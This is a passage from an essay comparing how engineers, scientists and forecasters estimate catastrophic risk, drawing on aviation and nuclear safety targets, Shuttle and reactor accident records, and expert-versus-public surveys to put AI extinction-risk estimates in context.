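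*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) called for a broad discussion before anybody built a mirror bacterium. Immune systems evolved to recognise ordinary bacteria and might fail to stop a mirror version, and the organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to eat it. According to McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the 300-page technical report that accompanied the article warns that mirror organisms could spread across the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction.

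The article has 38 authors, including Inglesby from the influenza dispute. Kate Adamala, the first author, had worked towards making mirror cells herself. She now fears irreversible ecological damage and loss of life, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. She also thinks making a mirror cell no longer requires breakthroughs that might never happen, and says she could list the remaining steps.

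These practitioners describe a disaster about as bad as the one in ESPAI's question, but their article gives no probability for it. An estimate would have to combine the chance that somebody makes mirror bacteria with the chance that the bacteria then cause a catastrophe. Suppose a biologist puts the second chance at 50%. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody will make the bacteria, her estimate of the total risk is 10%. If she expects the warning to reduce the chance of their being made to 1%, her estimate is 0.5%, though she considers them just as dangerous. A scientist who is very worried about a technology can therefore still give a low estimate for her own field if she expects colleagues not to build it.

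So far the warning has led mostly to discussion. *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) announced meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore during 2025, which several of the people who issued the warning helped to plan. Also in 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Scientists still disagree about how much of the research leading up to mirror cells should stop, because mirror molecules that can't reproduce may be useful as medicines. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project scientists, included mirror life among its reasons for setting its symbolic Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, and noted that governments had no plan for dealing with it.

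## What risk of disaster do engineers accept, and how well have their estimates held up?

The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria gave no probability, but engineers often have to, because regulators set numerical limits on how often an airliner's systems may fail or a reactor's core may be damaged. These limits are targets, not predictions. But engineers have also estimated the risks of particular machines, and some of those machines have since run long enough to test the estimates.

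### One in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new type of airliner is safe enough to fly. Its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the plane. Each such failure should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The limit is one in 10 million for failures that greatly reduce safety margins, and one in 100,000 for those that reduce them significantly.

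The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a single kind of failure, such as losing all hydraulic power, not to the whole aircraft. British regulators derived it for Concorde. They wanted the combined chance of all catastrophic system failures to be no more than one in 10 million per flight hour, but found it impractical to check each hazard against a combined total. So they assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways, a convenient round number, and gave each an equal share of the total.

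Suppose 1,000 planes of one type each fly for 60,000 hours. If the risk of one kind of catastrophic failure is exactly at the limit, there's about a 6% chance that it ever happens to any of the planes. If all 100 kinds are at the limit, we should expect six catastrophic failures across the fleet.

No manufacturer can test a plane for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead use methods such as the fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If a plane needs only one of two pumps, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of losing both in that hour is one in 10 billion. Multiplying the chances like this only works if the pumps fail independently, so engineers must look for a fire, a bird strike or a maintenance mistake that could disable both. Lipsitch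 and Inglesby found the same kind of problem in Fouchier's list of laboratory safeguards.

The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. A calculated probability of one in a billion also isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. Engineers calculate these probabilities assuming that airlines follow approved procedures for flying and maintenance, and they leave out the strength of the airframe, which has separate rules. The FAA says that the values aren't goals for the accident rate, so one in a billion isn't engineers' estimate of the chance of a crash.

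### One in 10,000

The nuclear target looks much less strict. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, aims for no more than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor-year (NRC, 1997). Core damage means the fuel overheats badly enough to break down or melt. It needn't hurt anyone if the building around the reactor keeps the radioactive material in. For a large release of radioactive material, the Commission proposed studying a guideline of one in a million.

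These goals are supposed to define "how safe is safe enough", but they don't replace the detailed regulations. According to another NRC paper, the Commission should use them generically and not to decide on individual licences. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how a plant compares with the objective. They list the sequences of events that could lead to core damage, estimate how often each would occur and add up the results.

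A small yearly risk adds up across an industry. Suppose the world has 400 reactors, close to the real number, and each just meets the American objective for 30 years. That is 12,000 reactor-years, and the same cumulative formula that turns an engineer's yearly risk into a risk per century gives:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^12,000 ≈ 70%

A nuclear engineer could therefore think that every reactor meets the target and still see a 70% chance of a core-damage accident somewhere within 30 years. Most people would call such an accident a disaster, though it falls far short of ESPAI's threshold, since a core can melt without killing anybody. Engineers evidently can work in a field where they expect a serious accident.

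### The Reactor Safety Study

American officials first relied on expert judgment to estimate the risk of a reactor disaster. In 1957 a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory found that a reactor that lost its coolant, emergency cooling and containment could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. The commission admitted that nobody knew, or ever would know, exactly how small the chance was.

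The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of 1975 was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. MIT professor Norman Rasmussen directed it with Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission. Their team spent three years and $3 million building fault trees for American reactors, and estimated the chance of a core melting at one in 20,000 per reactor-year.

Critics soon attacked both the numbers and how the government used them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) disputed the official position that the study showed reactors were safe. That year the NRC appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to a history on the NRC's website, the committee praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible", and objected that the executive summary used "soothing tones" and left out the uncertainty. The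 NRC accepted these findings.

The nuclear industry's supporters thought the figure was, if anything, too high. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended earlier work by the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study understated the risk by less than a factor of four, if at all, and probably overstated it. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the study's report number, compared the estimate with reactors' operating experience and concluded that it could not have understated the chance of a core melting. A reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted in 1979, and a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986.

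Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, counted three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one in 5,000, four times the study's estimate. The first two came within about 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the estimated rate. (They counted Fukushima once, though three reactors melted there. Counting melted cores instead would give five, or one in 3,000.)

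Three accidents are too few to measure a rate well. If the true rate had been one in 20,000, the average number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. Chernobyl was also a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team hadn't analysed. Without it, the chance of two or more accidents would have been about 17%, which isn't very surprising. So the study was probably too optimistic, but by far less than a factor of 1,000. The 1957 figure looks much worse. It was for a more severe accident, but Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactive material, and at one in a million, the chance of even one such release in 15,000 reactor-years would have been only 1.5%.

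Lewis's committee was right that Rasmussen's team had expressed too much confidence. Benjamin and colleagues say that Three Mile Island progressed to a meltdown mainly because the control room had inadequate instruments, a factor the study had left out, and that Chernobyl resulted mainly from operators' actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. They classify only Fukushima as a known risk, and concede that some people would dispute even that. Counting only known risks, they find a rate of one in 15,000, close to the study's figure. The team's estimates seem to have been fairly accurate for the accidents it considered, but it left out too many others.

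### A Shuttle launch every day for 300 years

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. An O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, had failed in cold weather. In his appendix to the official report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman described "enormous differences of opinion" about the risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

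The engineers didn't all agree with one another. Feynman collected these estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

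The manufacturer's engineers put the risk of a main engine destroying the Shuttle about 33 times lower than NASA's own engineers, who put it at 1 in 300 per flight. The manufacturer's engineers may have known the engines better or been biased in their favour. We can't tell which from the flight record. No main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle, but even if the risk had been 1 in 300, there would have been a 64% chance of no such loss over the whole programme.

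Feynman started his estimate for the boosters from the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs. With great care, the rate might fall below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000, and each Shuttle needed two boosters. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the Shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it should be.

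NASA had already set aside data on past failures at least once. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, describes an earlier study that put the boosters' historical failure rate at about 1 in 40. NASA replaced that figure with 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". Air Force reviewers found no quantitative justification for the change.

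Managers also treated successful flights as proof of safety. On earlier missions, hot gas had eroded O-rings, in one case to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. Managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't designed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it's still standing.

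NASA lost two Shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA official Bryan O'Connor said the agency's estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000. At that risk, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 1 in 11,000.

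The engineers were much nearer, but they were probably too optimistic about the early flights as well. In 2011 NASA recalculated the risk of those flights using what it had learned over 30 years. A newspaper report reproduced on the space history site collectSPACE gives the risk as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, which ended with the Challenger disaster. Orr (2015), a presentation on the Shuttle's software, quotes the NASA paper's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12, and gives 1 in 90 near the end of the programme.

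By the newspaper's figures, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, with about a 25% chance of losing at most one. It lost one, so the reassessment may be right, but it could also be somewhat too pessimistic. The reassessment was made with hindsight, but it is still a calculated estimate.

### Why the estimates missed

Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of NASA's perfection so that it would keep funding the agency, or may have sincerely believed it because they hardly communicated with their engineers. Either way, unlike the more pessimistic engineers, they didn't base their estimate on how often similar rockets had failed.

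Careful calculations of the Space Shuttle's risk also came out too low. Benjamin and colleagues, one of whom worked at NASA's headquarters, estimated that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed risk assessment would have found at the time. If the real risk was 1 in 10, the best available method would have given roughly 1 in 50. Such an assessment can include only accidents that somebody has thought of. In both Shuttle disasters, a fault in one part damaged another in a way that testing the parts separately was unlikely to reveal.

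The same authors found a similar problem in unmanned rockets. Initially, the total risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and three times for the American Atlas. The two were almost equal for the American Delta, because its designers had started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

An error of five or ten times would make little difference to a comparison with AI, since ten times one in 20,000 is still only one in 2,000. But fixing the accidents engineers have listed doesn't necessarily make the unlisted ones rarer. If a machine has a one in 5,000 chance of an accident that nobody has thought of, reducing the calculated risk from one in 20,000 to one in a million still leaves a total risk of about one in 5,000. The smallest calculated estimates are therefore the least trustworthy, as Ord and colleagues also argued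 about colliders.

Engineers can also be far too pessimistic. During the Apollo programme, a NASA risk assessment put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", Jones reports. NASA then landed astronauts on the Moon on six of seven attempts and lost nobody in space. According to Jones, the agency's head feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the risk assessments, which left the Shuttle's designers without a realistic estimate. The Apollo engineers' alarm may have helped them succeed, so the figure could have been reasonable when they calculated it, but it's hard to believe it was still right by the time of the landings.

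The reactor and Shuttle cases show that people who know a machine very well can misjudge its risk by a factor of ten, and that people with a reason to want a low number can be wrong by much more. These two cases don't show that engineers always underestimate danger, because people tend to reopen old estimates after an accident and rarely investigate why a machine turned out safer than its designers thought.

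### Would you board the plane?

In 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin popularized the question of whether you would board a plane if half its engineers saw a 10% chance of a crash. The standards and records above let us examine that question.

The comparison is right about tolerable risk by a huge margin. The Concorde limit for all catastrophic system failures comes to one in a million on a ten-hour flight. A 10% risk is 100,000 times higher. Even if the engineers were exaggerating a thousandfold, the risk would still be 100 times the limit. Lower figures from the other half of the engineers wouldn't help, because the manufacturer has to provide convincing evidence that a catastrophic failure won't happen. Disagreement on that scale among the people who built the plane would be a good reason to refuse approval.

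If NASA's reassessment is correct, though, the early Shuttle crews boarded a machine about that dangerous 25 times. Feynman thought that astronauts, like test pilots, should know their risks, and he honoured them for their courage. He objected to NASA encouraging ordinary citizens to fly on the Shuttle "as if it had attained the safety of an ordinary airliner". Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was among those killed on Challenger. Someone who understands a 10% risk may reasonably accept it for herself, but AI researchers would be accepting it for everybody else too. The analogy is therefore too mild, because a passenger can choose not to fly.

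Harris and Raskin's question works less well as a guide to what AI researchers know, because their 10% is an estimate based on judgment, as Giansiracusa objected. An aircraft engineer who gave a 10% chance of a crash would probably have found something badly wrong, so her figure would be much stronger evidence that the danger is real. But either figure would be an equally good reason not to certify a plane, because a regulator doesn't approve a design on the grounds that nobody can calculate its risk. The question is therefore better at showing that AI hasn't met an aviation standard of proof than that the true risk is 10%.

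The plane is also finished, while ESPAI asks about future advances in AI. A closer equivalent would be to ask the Wright brothers' contemporaries how likely aviation was to end in disaster. They would have had to consider bombers and planes that nobody had designed yet, and allow for later improvements in safety. Some AI researchers may already have lowered their estimates because they expect their colleagues to solve the worst problems before anyone builds the dangerous systems.

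But much of the improvement in flight has come from accidents. Benjamin and colleagues found that a new rocket's chance of failure typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each unexpected cause after it appeared. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), the NASA reassessment, found that the Shuttle barely became safer over its first 25 flights and improved significantly only after events such as the two disasters. Nobody could learn from human extinction this way. Smaller AI accidents might give enough warning, but NASA kept flying the Shuttle despite the warning from the eroded O-rings.

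Finally, a passenger who stays at home usually loses only a trip. Giving up advanced AI could mean giving up medical treatments and other benefits that most ESPAI respondents think likely. Suppose a woman has a disease that gives her a 30% chance of dying, and the only cure is at the plane's destination. A flight with a 10% chance of crashing would then raise her chance of survival from 70% to 90%. But she would be foolish to board if she could safely wait a week for a safer plane. Whether to delay AI similarly depends on what people would lose by waiting, how much safety work they would do in the meantime, and whether competitors would also wait, since a company that pauses to make its AI safer can't make the others pause.

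## Do experts see less risk in their own field than other people do?

The engineers who made the Shuttle's main engines rated them about 33 times safer than NASA's engineers did. Since the 1970s, researchers have looked for this pattern in whole professions by asking experts and other people the same questions about risk. They have often found it, but not always.

In the best-known of these studies, from the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups of Americans to rate the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Members of a business and community club ranked it eighth, and experts ranked it 20th. But the experts ranked X-rays seventh, while the other groups ranked them between 17th and 24th. The researchers concluded that experts' ratings closely followed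 the number of deaths each activity caused in a year, while other people also considered whether a hazard was new, dreadful or able to kill many people at once.

The "experts" were 15 people who assessed risks professionally, including a geographer, an economist and a lawyer. They didn't build reactors, so their low ranking of nuclear power wasn't a judgment about their own field. James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a more direct comparison in 1993. They asked members of the American Nuclear Society and the public about a plan to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the society's members saw much less risk in it.

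### Employers and disciplines

Experts also disagree with one another, partly according to who employs them. In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic compared toxicologists' views of chemicals with those of the public. Toxicologists paid much more attention to the dose, whereas many of the public thought of a chemical as simply safe or dangerous. But toxicologists in industry thought chemicals were less harmful than toxicologists in universities and government did. Since they were all toxicologists, expertise alone can't easily explain the difference.

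Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith found something similar in 1993 in a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their discipline, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, in federal organisations or in private laboratories. Life scientists aren't clearly outsiders on this subject, though, because a biologist who doesn't build reactors may still know more than a nuclear engineer about what radiation does to living tissue.

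Oil is a useful test, because climate change is a harm caused by the industry's products. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of more than 3,000 earth scientists, whom they asked whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among climatologists who published mainly on climate change, 97% said yes. Only 47% of economic geologists, who study deposits of ores and fuels, agreed, which was lower than the 58% that Gallup had found among the American public. (The sample included only 103 economic geologists, and the question was about the cause of warming, not how dangerous it is.)

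In 2012, Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer studied 1,077 engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry. The largest group, 36%, believed that people were the main cause of climate change, even though many of these professionals depended on fossil fuels for their living. Another 24% saw it mostly as a natural cycle. Sceptical views were more common among people who worked in oil and gas.

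### When the experts worry more

Nanotechnology, the use of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, is a counterexample. In 2007 Dietram Scheufele and colleagues compared 363 American nanotechnology scientists and engineers with 1,015 members of the public. About 20% of the scientists were concerned that the technology might cause new kinds of pollution, compared with 15% of the public. About 30% of the scientists and 20% of the public were concerned about new health problems. The public worried more than the scientists did about lost privacy and lost jobs.

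But in the same year, Michael Siegrist and colleagues published a comparison of 46 experts with 375 other people, in which the experts saw less risk across a range of nanotechnology applications. Both results can be right, because a chemist may be relaxed about nanotechnology as a whole and still know that nobody has properly tested what certain particles do in the lungs.

In 2001 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies and found little good evidence that experts judged risks differently from the public, or more accurately. One problem was that the experts often differed from the public in sex, age or education, and the researchers hadn't controlled for these differences. Suppose men rate a technology's risk at 4 out of 10 on average and women at 6, and that knowing about the technology makes no difference. If 90% of the experts and half of the public are men, the experts will average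 4.2 and the public 5. A researcher could easily mistake that gap for an effect of expertise.

In 2002, Lennart Sjöberg called the idea that experts judge risk simply by counting deaths an "urban legend" and pointed out that much of it rested on the 15 people Slovic had studied. His own work on nuclear-waste specialists suggested that they saw less risk than the public did, but that feelings shaped their ratings in much the same way as other people's.

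These criticisms weaken the claim that experts in general see less risk, but the evidence about practitioners is harder to dismiss. Nuclear professionals and industrial toxicologists both saw less danger in the technologies they worked with than comparison groups did. The nanotechnology surveys show that this pattern doesn't always hold and can change with the type of harm.

### One question across several fields

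Most of those studies used ratings or yes-or-no questions, so their results can't be compared with ESPAI's probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose AI estimates Grace and colleagues cite. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to asking experts in several fields the same question.

The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then debated in mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded, so for questions about the distant future the organisers gave prizes for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. They also gave prizes for persuasive arguments.

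The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. These were the median probabilities of extinction by 2100, with answers from a separate survey of the public:

| Group | Extinction from AI | Extinction from nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Experts on other risks | 2% | 0.19% |
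| Experts on the risk in question | 3% | 0.55% |
| Generalists in existential risk | 4.75% | 0.7% |
| Public | 2% | 2% |

The nuclear experts' estimate was about seven times the superforecasters', and the AI experts' was about eight times. The gap was even larger for disease. Bridget Williams reports that biorisk experts put the chance of extinction from engineered and natural pathogens combined at 1.01%, while superforecasters put it at 0.012%. Rose Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for engineered pathogens alone was 0.01%, so natural pathogens added little to their total. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts as a whole put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe from any cause, the experts gave 20% and the superforecasters 9%.

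Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, had expected that the experts might be more worried about everything. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he took the agreement as a sign that something other than trouble with small probabilities explained the gap over AI and nuclear weapons. But scientists have a long record of asteroid impacts to work from, so the agreement shows only that the experts could use good data. It can't show how well they judge dangers for which there is hardly any.

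### Did experts rate their own subject higher?

For both AI and nuclear weapons, experts on that risk thought it more likely to cause extinction than experts on other risks did. This is the opposite of what Slovic and his colleagues usually found when they compared experts with the public. But generalists, who study threats to humanity as a whole, gave higher figures than either group.

The evidence is weak because the groups were small. Only 13 nuclear experts answered the extinction question, so their median is the seventh-highest answer, and recruiting a few different people could have changed it considerably. Twenty-nine AI experts answered about AI, and the difference there between 3% and 2% is also too small to be strong evidence.

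The nuclear experts and the other experts both put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, and the nuclear experts gave slightly lower figures for 2030 and 2050. The two groups seem to disagree about how many people would survive. Dividing a group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe shows roughly how likely its members thought a catastrophe would be to kill almost everyone. The result is about 7% for the nuclear experts and 2.4% for the others.

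Much of that disagreement is probably about nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. The institute found that it was a major source of disagreement about extinction. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. One team remarked that most research on nuclear winter seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control. It couldn't tell whether these people had started campaigning because their results frightened them or had already been campaigners when they took up the research.

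Comparing groups can also mislead, because people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. A group can therefore look worried about its own field merely because it contains more worried people. Suppose a nuclear expert gives nuclear weapons a 0.5% chance of causing extinction and AI a 4% chance. Her estimate for nuclear weapons is higher than that of the typical expert on other risks, but she thinks AI is eight times as likely to cause extinction. To find out whether people favour their own field, researchers would need to compare each person's estimates across all the fields.

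Judging by the group medians, AI experts weren't the only ones who considered AI unusually dangerous. Experts on other risks gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction, more than three times the chance nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons. Superforecasters, who had no field to defend, thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. But they thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe, which needn't kill everyone, giving nuclear weapons a 4% chance and AI 2.13%. AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe.

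For pathogens, the available figures compare the biorisk experts only with superforecasters. The two groups gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes, such as a laboratory escape or an attack with a biological weapon, but very different ones for extinction. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the routes. Alternatively, the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The organisers asked about extinction from disease in separate surveys and left it out of the debates, because they feared that detailed discussion might give somebody dangerous ideas.

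### Risk specialists under another name

Most of the tournament's "experts" were not the people Ord's remark is about. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically worked on these issues in academic departments, research laboratories or think tanks. Karger describes them as people who study nuclear risk, biorisk or AI, along with some from industry with a strong record of looking into frontier questions.

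Williams gives the most detailed account of one group, 14 biorisk experts. Eight were graduate students and four were policy researchers, though some had more than one role. Six specialised in health security, two in technology policy and two in forecasting infectious disease. Only one specialised in synthetic biology and one in bioengineering, the areas closest to making new organisms. The 1.01% estimate comes from the last survey, when only seven experts remained, and possibly none of them had ever altered a virus.

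AI experts may have been similar. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, wrote that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). But he met only a small fraction of the participants, so some of the 30 or so AI experts may well have been practitioners.

The way the institute recruited people probably raised the experts' estimates. It advertised in academic departments but also approached organisations that work on existential risk and posted on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that takes such risks very seriously. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute expects that its biorisk experts were more worried than those at an ordinary global health security conference would be. A reader of its announcement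 points out that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed for all four months of debate may have been unusually open to the idea of a catastrophe.

The tournament's AI experts gave only 3%, while the typical practitioner in that year's ESPAI gave 5%. This is surprising, because Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) linked familiarity with AI safety to greater concern. Part of the explanation must be that ESPAI asked a broader question. A machine takeover that left eight billion people alive would count for ESPAI but not for the tournament. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that only risk specialists give high estimates for AI.

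### Who has been right so far

If experts worried more because they knew their subject better, they should also predict its near future better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions that could be checked by 2025, on subjects such as AI, bioweapons and clean energy. Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than the public, but the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

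The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, though most experts still hadn't expected it. The institute looked at three results on standard tests of language models and at the gold medal that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average across the four results, experts had given a 24.6% probability to what happened, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. For the gold medal, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

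The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.6 million tonnes that year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure and 60 times the actual amount. The experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

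Neither result is much evidence about the risk of extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts and how much long-term risk they saw. Someone can predict next year's AI test scores well without knowing whether a machine that passes every test would be dangerous.

Different views on whether very capable systems would arrive don't explain most of the disagreement over AI. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential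 risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of arguing.

### AI experts and the American public

On most questions about AI, experts are more positive than the public. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center published a comparison of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults. Pew found the experts among authors and speakers at AI conferences, so they resembled ESPAI's respondents much more closely than the tournament's experts did. Of the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public, but only 15% of the experts, felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

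The public was also more pessimistic about jobs, with 64% of the public sample expecting AI to leave fewer jobs in the country, compared with 39% of the experts. But more than half of both groups worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI, which suggests that many experts see some risk in it.

Among the experts Pew surveyed, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Men make up most of the field, so some of the gap between experts and the public may reflect who works in AI, which would fit Rowe and Wright's criticism. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Kraus and her colleagues had found a similar split by employer among toxicologists 33 years earlier.

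Extinction fits this pattern less well. In the tournament, nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from their subject at 0.55%, while the public put it at 2%. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, slightly above the public's 2%. The public's figures can change enormously with the form of the question. AI experts may be unusual in being more hopeful than the public about the technology as a whole but at least as worried about extinction.

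Pew finished surveying its experts in October 2024, about two months before AI Impacts collected the answers behind ESPAI's 10% median. Many respondents could have answered both surveys without contradicting themselves. Suppose a researcher sees an 80% chance that AI makes life much better, a 10% chance that it changes little and a 10% chance that it ends in extinction or disempowerment. She would probably tell Pew that she expects a positive effect. Her neighbour, who expects AI to take his job and fill the internet with lies but sees only a 1% chance of extinction, would say he expects a negative one. Pew would record him as more pessimistic, although her estimate of the worst outcome is ten times his.

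## Why would experts seldom expect their own field to cause a catastrophe?

Experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.55% for nuclear weapons and about 1% for disease, and few subjects are more dangerous. A bridge engineer would presumably give a far lower figure for her own field. A low figure is reassuring if it's correct, but much less so if it's low because everyone who was frightened has left the field.

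### Most fields couldn't do it

The simplest explanation is that most fields can't cause a global catastrophe, and their members know it. To harm people everywhere, a technology needs a way to reach them. A virus spreads by itself, governments can launch thousands of nuclear weapons, and some gases last long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere. A bridge collapse harms only the people on or under the bridge, so an engineer can reasonably put the risk of global catastrophe from bridges at zero.

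If this is right, practitioners should give higher figures in fields with a known route to disaster. The evidence is scattered but consistent with this. Szilard thought all-out nuclear war likely, and the typical biologist in 2007 saw a 10% chance that research would help a bioterrorist within five years. People with no stake in a field should also agree that the risks are low. The superforecasters gave even lower figures than the specialists for both nuclear weapons and disease, which would be odd if the specialists were playing down an obvious danger.

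History gives this explanation only limited support. Suppose 50 fields had each carried a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe over the past century. The chance of no catastrophe would be 0.95^50, or about 8%, so it's unlikely that every field is that dangerous. But if only three fields had carried that risk, the chance of no catastrophe would be 86%, and nobody could tell from the record which three they were.

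Experts can also be unaware of a way their field could cause a catastrophe. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safe replacement for flammable or toxic refrigerants. A refrigeration chemist of the time would have had good evidence for putting the chance of a catastrophe from his field near zero. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland showed that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with them, later pointed out that if industry had used bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones, a catastrophic ozone hole would have covered the whole world by the 1970s, before anyone was ready for it.

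Still, this explanation probably accounts for most low figures in most fields. It's least convincing for nuclear engineering, virology and parts of chemistry, where the work could clearly lead to mass deaths.

### Worried people leave

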